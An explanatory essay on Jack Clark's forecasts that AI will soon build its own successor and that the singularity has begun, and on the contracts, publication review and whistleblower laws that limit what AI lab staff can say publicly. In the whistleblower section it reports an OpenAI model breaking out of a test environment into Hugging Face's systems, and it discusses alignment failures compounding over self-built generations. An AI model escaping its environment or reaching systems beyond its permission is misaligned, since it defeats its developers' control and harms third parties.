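The evidence for a "creature" is much thinner than for either of these, and consists mainly of Anthropic's finding that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more often behaved as though it knew it was an AI system. Clark compares this to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer. In a preamble, he explains that his argument does not depend on AI being conscious. He finds it frightening enough that developers can neither fully explain nor predict such behaviour. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't require describing AI as a creature.

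The essay's policy proposal is modest. Clark wants AI companies to spend less time persuading people and more time listening. He also asks the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on whatever worries people most, such as jobs, children's safety or misaligned systems. Much of the response, especially an attack by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was about Clark's motives.

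### The forecast about AI building its successor

In May 2026 Clark said on a podcast that he was scared of the technology he was building. The same month, in *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gave numerical estimates for one of his reasons, arguing that AI would probably soon be able to develop its own successor with no human involvement. He revised his estimate of the date in October.

| Date | Event, as Clark describes it | Forecast |
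|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2026, start of essay | An AI system that could plausibly build its own successor | "60%+" by the end of 2028 |
| 4 May 2026, end of essay | A frontier model able to train a successor version of itself | About 60% by the end of 2028; 30% for 2027 |
| 12 October 2026 | "Full" recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely in 2027, where he had thought 2028 more likely; no probability given |

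The essay bases its case on many benchmarks, each of which Clark admits is flawed. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. In 2022, models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person 30 seconds about half the time. By 2026, they could do the same with tasks that would take about 12 hours. On an Anthropic test of making a small model train faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from 2.9 times to 52 times in under a year. A researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People were still ahead on some tests, such as turning raw language models into useful ones, where the best AI agents scored between 25 and 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for versions that human experts had made.

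From this he concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. Research is harder to judge. He argues that most progress in the field comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes little inspiration. But he thinks some creativity is necessary, and he did not expect the event in 2027 because AI lacked it. He also explains why the event would be dangerous. If an alignment method works 99.9 per cent of the time and each AI builds the next, the errors compound, and after 500 generations it works only about 61 per cent of the time.

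Clark stresses that he used public information, so an outsider can check nearly every step, and he reveals few secrets from inside Anthropic. But two of his examples are the company's own published results, and he thanks Marina Favaro for comments on a draft. She later co-wrote Anthropic's June post about self-improvement with him.

A benchmark called TasteVal prompted the October revision, which came in issue 476. It tests whether AI has "research taste", here meaning the ability to design good experiments and learn from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat a baseline drawn from 24 human experts, and frontier models' scores had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. Clark took these results and the year's breakthroughs in mathematics as a sign that AI was starting to gain the creativity it had lacked.

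The TasteVal result is a sign of only part of what Clark had said was missing. TasteVal gives the AI a fixed research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose a good one, and choosing an unorthodox problem is a large part of what he had in mind. The size of his revision is also unclear. In May his figures left a little over 30 per cent for 2028, almost the same as for 2027, so a small change of mind would have put 2027 ahead. Readers can't tell whether he now gives 2027 a 35 per cent chance or 60.

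### The IMF lecture: "The singularity is here"

On 17 October Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. Clark (2026) published the text in *Import AI 477* two days later under the title "In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun".

Clark uses "singularity" to mean a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. In issue 480 he put the threshold at the point where progress outpaces people's ability to make sense of it. He also quotes a much stricter definition from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

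He argues that AI has already transformed programming, and that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. In 2026, he says, AI also began to do original scientific work. He reasons that because frontier science takes creativity, an AI that can do it should be able to succeed in many other fields, including AI research. He adds that the world has only about ten million scientists and good ideas have been getting harder to find, so a billion additional virtual scientists would change the rate of discovery and therefore of economic growth.

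For the second step, he lists results from several fields. In mathematics, AI had produced solutions to famous problems, including the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, some already in trials. AI systems were also operating laboratory equipment remotely. He says the same general model produced most of these results, which is his best reason for treating them as one trend.

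He adds that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, had risen from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent. On FrontierMath it had risen from 2 to 94 per cent. His most striking example is TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high 80s per cent. Its responses disputed some of the official answers, and when the physicists checked, they found mistakes in their own calculations. The final score was 49 out of 50.

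These examples show that AI is becoming very good at scientific reasoning. The lecture's bigger claim is that the pace "of not just AI, but science as a whole" will increase, and that this has begun. The examples may not support that claim if they come mainly from fields where results can be tested quickly. A computer can run a program or check a proof in seconds, so AI is easy to train on both and its results are quick to confirm. Testing a drug in people takes years, however quickly someone designs it. In issue 455, Clark had warned that mathematics and computer science might be "oddly amenable" to AI and prove to be exceptions. Most of the new discoveries he could point to by October were in mathematics, but he did not repeat the warning in Bangkok.

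His newsletter contains good evidence of the difficulty. In issue 475 he covered a test in which AI ran a mostly automated laboratory, and the best model passed 45.3 per cent of the tasks. In issue 478 he covered a researcher who worked with a team of AI agents to design a new magnetic compound for semiconductors. In simulations, the compound's atoms became disordered at about 680°C, but making that kind of material takes at least 900°C. The agents saved months of theoretical work, but standard methods probably can't make the compound.

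Clark acknowledged this problem, telling his audience that a large number of proposed drugs would be little use if only a handful could be tested. He urged governments to build laboratories and robots and to speed up the route from lab to clinic. But if science needs all that first, much of the acceleration is still a forecast. Clark's lecture gives no figures for how quickly any field outside computing, or science as a whole, is making discoveries. Mathematics is a strong candidate for having entered the singularity by his own definition, since AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, but he has not shown that pharmacology or materials science has done so.

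The economic forecast is weaker still. Clark said that in-house modelling projected US output would reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI could do a broad range of tasks by itself and businesses adopted it quickly. Sceptics would mainly dispute those assumptions. US output was a little over $30 trillion in 2025, so the forecast implies growth of 7 to 8 per cent a year. Growth that fast would be extraordinary after inflation but much less so before it, and Clark did not say whether the figure was adjusted. Even so, the forecast is a large change from March 2025, when he was pessimistic about growth.

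He ended by calling for strict human oversight of AI in biology, and said that AI research will probably need rules of its own and that developers must go "slowly and deliberately". He told his readers that the lecture had focused on benefits and that he would write more about the risks in later issues. The next five issues covered papers as usual, including several about AI systems misbehaving, but none discussed an objection to the claim that the singularity had begun.

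### How the newsletter travels

Import AI reaches people who never open it, because journalists can use it to find papers to write about. A news story from Clark's time at OpenAI, excerpted beneath his biography, describes him as the expert "who first flagged the paper in his weekly AI research newsletter". The excerpt doesn't identify the paper.

Clark also gives journalists a ready-made story. His October 2025 essay had optimism in its title and ended on hope, but one resulting headline, in Tom's Guide, was *Anthropic co-founder warns that you should be afraid of AI*. It mentioned only the fear and turned Clark's account of his own feelings into advice to the reader.

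The forecast in issue 455 fared better. It drew partly on technical papers such as the one behind PostTrainBench, the test in which agents scored about half as well as human experts. Clark covered that paper in issue 449, then used it in issue 455 as one of a dozen or so pieces of evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* then reported the forecast's 60 and 30 per cent figures and explained that they rested mainly on benchmark trends. Each piece cites the one before it, so the newsletter clearly shaped this story. In June Anthropic published the post by Favaro and Clark on the same subject, with figures from inside the company, and it got far more coverage. The newsletter may have served as a first draft of that post, but a shared author and a gap of a month don't prove it.

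A second story, in issue 475 in early October, summarised a paper by Google DeepMind researchers on what happens when AI produces more ideas than laboratories can test. The researchers expected AI scientists to run short of physical resources rather than ideas, and proposed a market in which AI agents would bid for laboratory time and earn royalties when an experiment confirmed their idea. Clark commented that the world should prepare for a boom in demand for scientific equipment. Within two weeks he told finance officials in Bangkok that there were too few laboratories and that countries should build more. He left out the proposed market and argued for public investment instead of a way to allocate equipment.

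Clark did not cite the DeepMind paper in the lecture, so the link is an inference from the timing and the argument, although he says that speeches like this one "draw heavily from the newsletter". He also turns talks into newsletter issues. The Berkeley talk became issue 431, and his *Import AI 458* (2026) printed a lecture he had given at Oxford. Nobody has shown that any government changed a plan because of what it read or heard. Clark said in Bangkok that he had told governments for ten years to build data centres and power stations, and that "not many policymakers listened".

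His other positions make the newsletter's influence even harder to isolate. He sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024 and has taken part in OECD working groups. An official who takes his view seriously may be responding to his committee role or to his position as co-founder of Anthropic. Still, the newsletter seems to earn him trust. Willison wrote that he tends to ignore grand predictions from labs that are raising money and lobbying, but that Clark's "excellent long-running newsletter" made him take this one more seriously.

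### What Clark discloses about his stake

Introducing the IMF lecture, Clark described himself as a narrator of what is happening in AI, an agent behind it, and a translator between communities. He said he was trying to be truthful and "clear about my own culpability". He was more candid about his role than most executives are, and he identified the difficulty of reporting that AI is speeding up while helping to speed it up.

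On the newsletter's Substack page, Clark lists his jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI, Bloomberg and The Register but doesn't mention shares. The ten regular issues from the autumn of 2026 don't mention his stake in Anthropic either. 字母榜 reports that in September 2026 Forbes put him on its list of the 400 richest Americans, with a fortune of $15.5 billion. Presumably nearly all of it is Anthropic stock. When Barr, his old editor, asked in January 2025 for an interview about becoming a billionaire, Clark replied that it was "really not my style". Readers of his forecasts have a practical reason to want to know how wealthy he is, even though modesty about wealth is usually a virtue.

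His public positions could both help and hurt Anthropic financially. Governments that build data centres and automated laboratories will create demand for what Anthropic sells, and an audience that believes the singularity has begun will probably value its shares more highly. But in the same lecture he also asked for binding rules and a slower pace of development, which would cost the company money, at least in the short run.

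Writers outside the labs, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, have a simpler position. Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, writes a long weekly newsletter on AI. His *AI #138 Part 2* covers state bills, opinion polls, the chip trade and the week's interviews, so his subject is the argument about AI as much as the research. He praised Clark's Berkeley talk as "sincere" and "excellent", then gave separate sections to a hostile response and to a better way of disagreeing. Clark seldom sets out a dispute like that. Mowshowitz can't see unreleased models, but this matters less than one might expect because Clark's regular issues rely almost entirely on public papers and announcements.

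## What employees of AI companies are allowed to say

Clark bases his forecasts mostly on public papers, so he can publish nearly all of his reasoning. An employee whose forecast is based on an unreleased model can publish less because of contracts, company review, share ownership and securities law.

### Confidentiality terms

Confidentiality terms forbid staff from disclosing what they learn at work, such as a new model's test results or the size of the next training run. These terms are standard at many technology companies and usually still apply after someone leaves. An employer can dismiss a current employee who breaks them and sue a former one.

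Employees can share their opinions as long as they don't reveal the confidential facts behind them. Hubinger could publish an extinction estimate of more than 10 per cent, but confidentiality would normally cover any unpublished experiment that had shaped it. Readers therefore often get an insider's conclusion without the evidence needed to check it. A researcher who can't describe an alarming test may also struggle to explain why they are alarmed. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that confidentiality suppresses conclusions too, complaining that broad agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

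### Non-disparagement clauses and OpenAI's exit papers

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticism of a current or former employer. It applies even to criticism based entirely on public information, so it can prohibit opinions that confidentiality terms allow. Someone bound by one could probably still forecast AGI by 2028 or say that AI in general is dangerous, but could not safely call that employer reckless.

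Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company. Its paperwork told them that to keep their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, they had to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims, but this one also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms and barred signatories from acknowledging that it existed.

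Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of that equity, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars. Former staff also feared that OpenAI would stop them from selling their shares, which did not trade on an exchange and could be sold only at events the company organised.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this put nearly $2 million of his money at risk. He had worked on preparing for AGI, and he told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained by August. The exit terms therefore applied to some of the people best placed to criticise how the company handled risk.

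Vox's Kelsey Piper made the agreement public on 17 May, and Willison (2024) reproduced the central passage of her report the same day. Sam Altman apologised on X. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and wrote about the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

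Vox published a second report on 22 May, based on company documents. One was a separation letter signed by Kwon. According to an extract posted by Hasnain, it said that people with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the exit papers in two cases expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time. Gizmodo took Altman's signature on related company documents as a sign that he had known. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his apology harder to accept at face value. Kwon has even less of an excuse, because the letter he signed stated the requirement.

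The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and released former staff from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Confidentiality terms stayed in force. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release freed a majority of past employees. Some observers doubted that it had reached so many, because few people announced that they had been released. Piper was confident that it had, and pointed out that most people who get such an email don't post about it.

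For about five years, the silence of OpenAI's former staff was poor evidence that they were satisfied with the company. The agreement also barred those who signed it from revealing that it existed, so readers had no way to know they should discount the silence.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The letter came out less than two weeks later. Kokotajlo was one of its 13 signatories, of whom 11 were present or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

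1. The company will not ban criticism that concerns risk, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
2. It will give present and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. It will let them raise those concerns in public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

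The first principle directly addressed the exit agreements. The fourth was the most demanding because it would sometimes let an employee break a confidentiality agreement. The signatories tried to narrow it by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. Neither response committed the company to the four principles, and an internal hotline meets only part of the second, since the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with outsiders. A later case may help explain why they wanted one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the New York Times reported that month that staff had warned OpenAI's executives that model tests were poorly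 supervised, and that the executives had dismissed the warning to avoid delaying releases.

### Review before publication

Labs commonly require researchers to get approval before they publish work done for the company. Managers can refuse, ask for changes or delay approval until the result is out of date. A blocked paper is harder for the public to notice than a banned opinion, because outsiders seldom learn that the paper exists.

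In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its process for publishing research. Some papers now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists. Three of the former scientists said the group was most reluctant to release papers with ideas that competitors could use and papers that made Google's own Gemini models look bad, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Google DeepMind said its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

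Wired, citing four anonymous sources, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, an economist who departed in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between real research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

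beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* records that OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope, and that it had hired a chief economist. Landymore's *Closed Book* describes a memo to staff in which Kwon gave a fuller defence, arguing that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions to the resulting problems as well as publish research about them. That is a fair description of the company's responsibilities, but it doesn't explain why the research should wait for the solution. People whose jobs are at risk might want to see the findings before OpenAI has a remedy to announce.

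Companies have good reasons to review some research before publication. A paper can give away a method that cost millions of dollars to develop, or describe a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse, and even Miles Brundage, who left the company partly over its publishing limits, thinks some constraints are reasonable in industry. These reasons justify holding back a useful technique, but not holding back a finding because it embarrasses the company. Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened. A fair reviewer would treat flattering and damaging results alike if they revealed the same amount of technical detail.

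### Unvested shares

Equity discourages employees from speaking bluntly, even when no rule forbids it. Companies usually grant shares that vest over several years, and people who resign or lose their jobs forfeit whatever has not vested. An employee who expects to be dismissed for a blunt post can calculate how much unvested equity it would cost them.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, although early staff presumably hold far more than recent recruits.

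A listing could weaken this control, since staff could sell vested shares on an exchange without an invitation from the company. They may have to wait, because existing shareholders often face a lock-up, a period when they cannot sell. Anthropic considered making it longer than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. On the day trading began, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked whether the newly rich would leave. People who no longer need the salary also risk less by speaking frankly, though those with years of vesting left have more to lose than before.

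### The quiet period around Anthropic's share offering

US securities law restricts what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares to the public, a time lawyers call the quiet period. The company must describe its business and its risks in a prospectus and avoid other statements that could increase demand for the shares too early. It can still make ordinary business announcements. If it breaks the rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 Google reprinted a Playboy interview with its founders in its prospectus because the magazine had published it while the offering was pending.

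Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026 and began presenting the share offer to investors on 10 November. In its notice, Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. The company said it would make the offer only through a prospectus and could not sell any shares until the registration took effect.

These rules are aimed at the company and people who speak for it. An executive's forecast that AI will soon transform the economy could look like a sales pitch, while an engineer's personal fear of extinction hardly would. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company therefore has a commercial reason to care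 about employees' alarming posts, even when securities law does not cover them.

It is unclear whether Anthropic tightened its own rules for staff during the offering. The boldest statements of the autumn, including Dario Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown and Clark's lecture to the IMF, came before the public filing. Clark kept publishing Import AI in November, but he is a co-founder and those issues mostly covered other people's research, so this is weak evidence about what junior staff could write.

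Because of the listing, staff must now avoid tipping off investors with unpublished results that would move the share price. The listing also gave them some protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act shields employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. An Anthropic researcher who believes the company has misled investors about a safety problem can report that to the SEC.

### What whistleblower law protects

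Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a particular law. An employee who warns that AI could kill everyone within ten years is not accusing anyone of breaking a law. They are describing a harm that has not happened and work that is mostly legal, and they often blame a whole industry.

Whistleblower law may not protect even a precise warning. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body, and they think it unclear whether the law would have protected that person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, require the warning to be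 about a legal violation.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does it protect public statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law's rules for developers | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Shareholder fraud | No |
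| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Present and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Sometimes, for instance when official channels fail or danger is imminent |

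*California SB 53* (2025) is the first of these written for AI developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. These provisions protect staff who report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but they don't cover posts on X, even accurate ones.

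Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported critics' complaints that the changes had weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" seems too strong, because large developers must now run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which makes part of the letter's second principle compulsory. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must also show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This burden matters because motives are often disputed. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a risky product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

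The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. It would let staff report to Congress as well as to regulators, prevent contracts from waiving their rights, and allow those who suffered retaliation to win back their jobs with double back pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had still not settled the matter in mid-September, when the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that whistleblower protections "deserve Congress's attention" (ARI, 2026).

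Sayidali and Koch also helped write *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed critique of the bill. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object that an employee would have to prove both a danger and the company's failure to respond appropriately, so an employer could defend itself with any token response. They also want the bill to cover unvested equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether staff can recover it, and to protect public disclosure when other routes have failed.

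The EU's whistleblower directive already protects some public disclosures, although it will probably do little for a researcher employed in San Francisco. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel for reporting them. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee worried about a future harm can sometimes report a present breach, such as a skipped assessment.

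SB 53 has a similar effect, because it penalises large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. California's general whistleblower law lets any employee report such a breach, including employees outside SB 53's narrow definition. The law therefore protects a researcher who reports that the company is ignoring its framework, but it may not protect one who reports that the framework is far too weak.

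## Leaving a lab to write

An employee who thinks a company's safety framework is far too weak can resign and say so in public. Several people have left OpenAI since 2024 and published warnings, forecasts or policy proposals. They no longer need the company's approval to publish, but they have lost access to the unreleased models and test results that make insiders' writing valuable.

### What a leaver gains and gives up

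Confidentiality terms still bind people who leave a lab, but no manager reviews their drafts, and the lab can't fire them for a blunt post. Readers also have less reason to suspect that an employer's interests shaped the argument. Former employees can be less independent than they seem, though, since they may still own shares in the company and have friends who work there.

In exchange, the leaver loses access to new models, internal data and the colleagues who would have caught a mistake. The test results they remember matter little once the lab has replaced the model, often within months. Their knowledge of who can delay a release, or what happens when a safety team objects, stays useful until the managers or the rules change. Former insiders are therefore more reliable sources on how a lab behaves than on what its newest model can do.

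### Miles Brundage's reasons

*Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, which Miles Brundage published in October 2024, is the fullest first-hand account of this exchange. Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led policy research and then became senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that job he told executives and the board how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he distinguished it from whether the company and the world were on course to be ready in time.

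He left partly because he could not publish on everything he thought important. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's limits on publishing, but they had become too much for him now that the company was so prominent and people reviewed its output from so many angles. He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial but was "sure there has been some bias", and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and he expected to be more effective at preparing the rest of the world from outside the company.

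Brundage also wanted people to believe him when he said that AI was improving quickly. He had once argued that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of people's time, because many good policies don't depend on exactly when AI reaches some ability. He changed his mind after concluding that most policymakers won't act unless they think a matter is urgent. An OpenAI employee would have trouble persuading them, because claims of rapid progress "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". He hoped that people would take the same claim more seriously from someone outside the industry.

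He admitted he would lose some information about the state of the art. He thought public evidence was enough to justify urgency, and that there wasn't "actually a large gap" in ability between the labs' private models and publicly available ones.

Brundage's own post contains a counterexample. He wrote that people inside frontier labs increasingly understood that a model can perform better with more computing power while answering, as well as during training, but that public analysis of the policy implications had only just begun in earnest. The gap in abilities between internal and public models may also have grown since then, as Anthropic's internal use of Mythos suggests. Public evidence probably supports his narrow claim that governments should hurry, but it is much less useful for predicting what a particular lab will be able to do in six months.

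Brundage was puzzled that people in industry found it easier to "feel" that AGI was coming, when they used much the same systems as everyone else. He had some hypotheses but didn't give them. One possibility is that labs attract believers, whose conviction spreads to their colleagues. If so, someone who leaves loses less evidence than they might fear, and may judge the evidence better from outside.

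Brundage kept some ties to OpenAI. He thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, among others, for comments on drafts of the post. OpenAI offered his next organisation funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him it would not review the results before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to. Early access would have restored some of the knowledge he was losing by leaving, but it would have come from the company he wanted to judge impartially.

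### From a resignation post to an auditing institute

Brundage still writes regularly on Substack and advises the research group Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, according to *Miles Brundage*, his profile at the think tank IFP, where he is a fellow. His main project is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit he co-founded in 2025 and launched on 15 January 2026. Fortune (2026) described its purpose as stopping AI companies from evaluating their own work.

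Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wants independent auditors to verify what frontier labs claim about safety and security, and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. He published a long paper on the subject at the same time. Its title page lists 28 affiliations, including universities, think tanks and an insurer of AI risks, but according to the paper, only Brundage, as corresponding author, necessarily endorses all of it (Brundage, 2026). In April he discussed the weaknesses of California's SB 53 and a similar New York law in the podcast episode *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). He also argued for auditing the whole organisation that builds the models instead of one model at a time.

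This work goes beyond what Brundage could do with public evidence. Anyone can see from benchmark scores that AI is improving, but an auditor would need internal records to check whether a company's staff followed their own safety procedure last month. If AVERI succeeds, some outsiders will have the kind of access that Brundage gave up.

AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried", The Decoder reported. They may well know better than anyone which practices need an audit. But many presumably own shares in companies that AVERI wants audited, so even an institute founded for the sake of independence has some ties to the industry.

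### Four other departures

Brundage described the job he was leaving as essentially his dream job, and he left on good terms. The four former OpenAI employees in the table left in different circumstances and have since earned their living in different ways.

| | Daniel Kokotajlo | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Steven Adler | Rosie Campbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role at OpenAI | Researcher on governance and preparing for AGI | Researcher on controlling AI smarter than people | Safety researcher who had led product safety | Policy researcher who worked with Brundage on AGI readiness |
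| Departure | April 2024; resigned and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause | April 2024; OpenAI fired him, alleging a leak | November 2024; resigned, and announced it in January 2025 | November 2024; resigned after OpenAI broke up the readiness team |
| Outlet | Scenarios and forecasts, including *AI 2027* | "Situational Awareness" and letters to investors | A newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, and press articles | A personal Substack |
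| Main claim | Superintelligence may come within years, and the labs are not ready to control it | AGI is plausible by 2027, and the US government should secure the labs | Competition pushes labs to cut corners, and none has solved alignment | OpenAI's culture had changed, and she could work for safe AGI better outside |
| Source of income | A non-profit that relies on donations | An investment fund | Unclear | A non-profit |
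| Present activity | Leads the AI Futures Project and revises its forecasts | Runs the fund | Independent writing and research, as of 2025 | Managing director of Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare, as of 2025 |

Kokotajlo has the strongest claim to have given up money to speak freely, although he presumably kept his equity after OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel it. If so, he has been warning the public about a company in which he owned a stake.

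Adler posted on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible can end up racing against others that cut corners. In an October 2025 essay for the New York Times, he described a problem with erotic content that his team had found in 2021 and asked OpenAI to publish data showing that it had dealt with newer harms to users' mental health. The essay made good use of knowledge that lasts, since he could tell what evidence the company could collect without having seen its latest model.

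Campbell's farewell message was milder. She wrote that she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the previous year and by the loss of people who had shaped the company's culture. She gave Brundage's departure as one of her reasons.

Aschenbrenner was dismissed, and accounts of the reason differ. *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, says that he leaked an internal memo warning that the lab's defences could not stop state hackers. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had sent the security memo to board members, and that the alleged leak was a different document, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He believed that the memo had contributed to his dismissal. Either way, he did not choose to leave, so his later writing is not evidence that he gave up a job in order to speak.

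### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. It is 165 pages long and free to read. Its central argument extrapolates "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. Halving the computing power needed for the same result counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

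Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power and efficiency were each growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or half an order of magnitude. Together they would multiply effective compute by about ten every year, and by about 10,000 over the four years from 2023 to 2027.

Aschenbrenner estimated that an increase of at least that size had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschool child (GPT-2) to that of a clever secondary school pupil (GPT-4) between 2019 and 2023. He thought another increase of similar size might produce a system as capable as an expert. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it a computer and time to work. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could do all the work he and his friends did as AI researchers.

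If AI can do that job, a lab can run millions of copies of it. Aschenbrenner argued that these copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, leading to superintelligence by about 2030. In a passage quoted by the news site ForkLog, he wrote that superintelligence might then complete a century of technological progress in under ten years. He therefore wanted the US government to protect the labs' secrets from China, and he expected the government to take over AGI development by the end of the decade.

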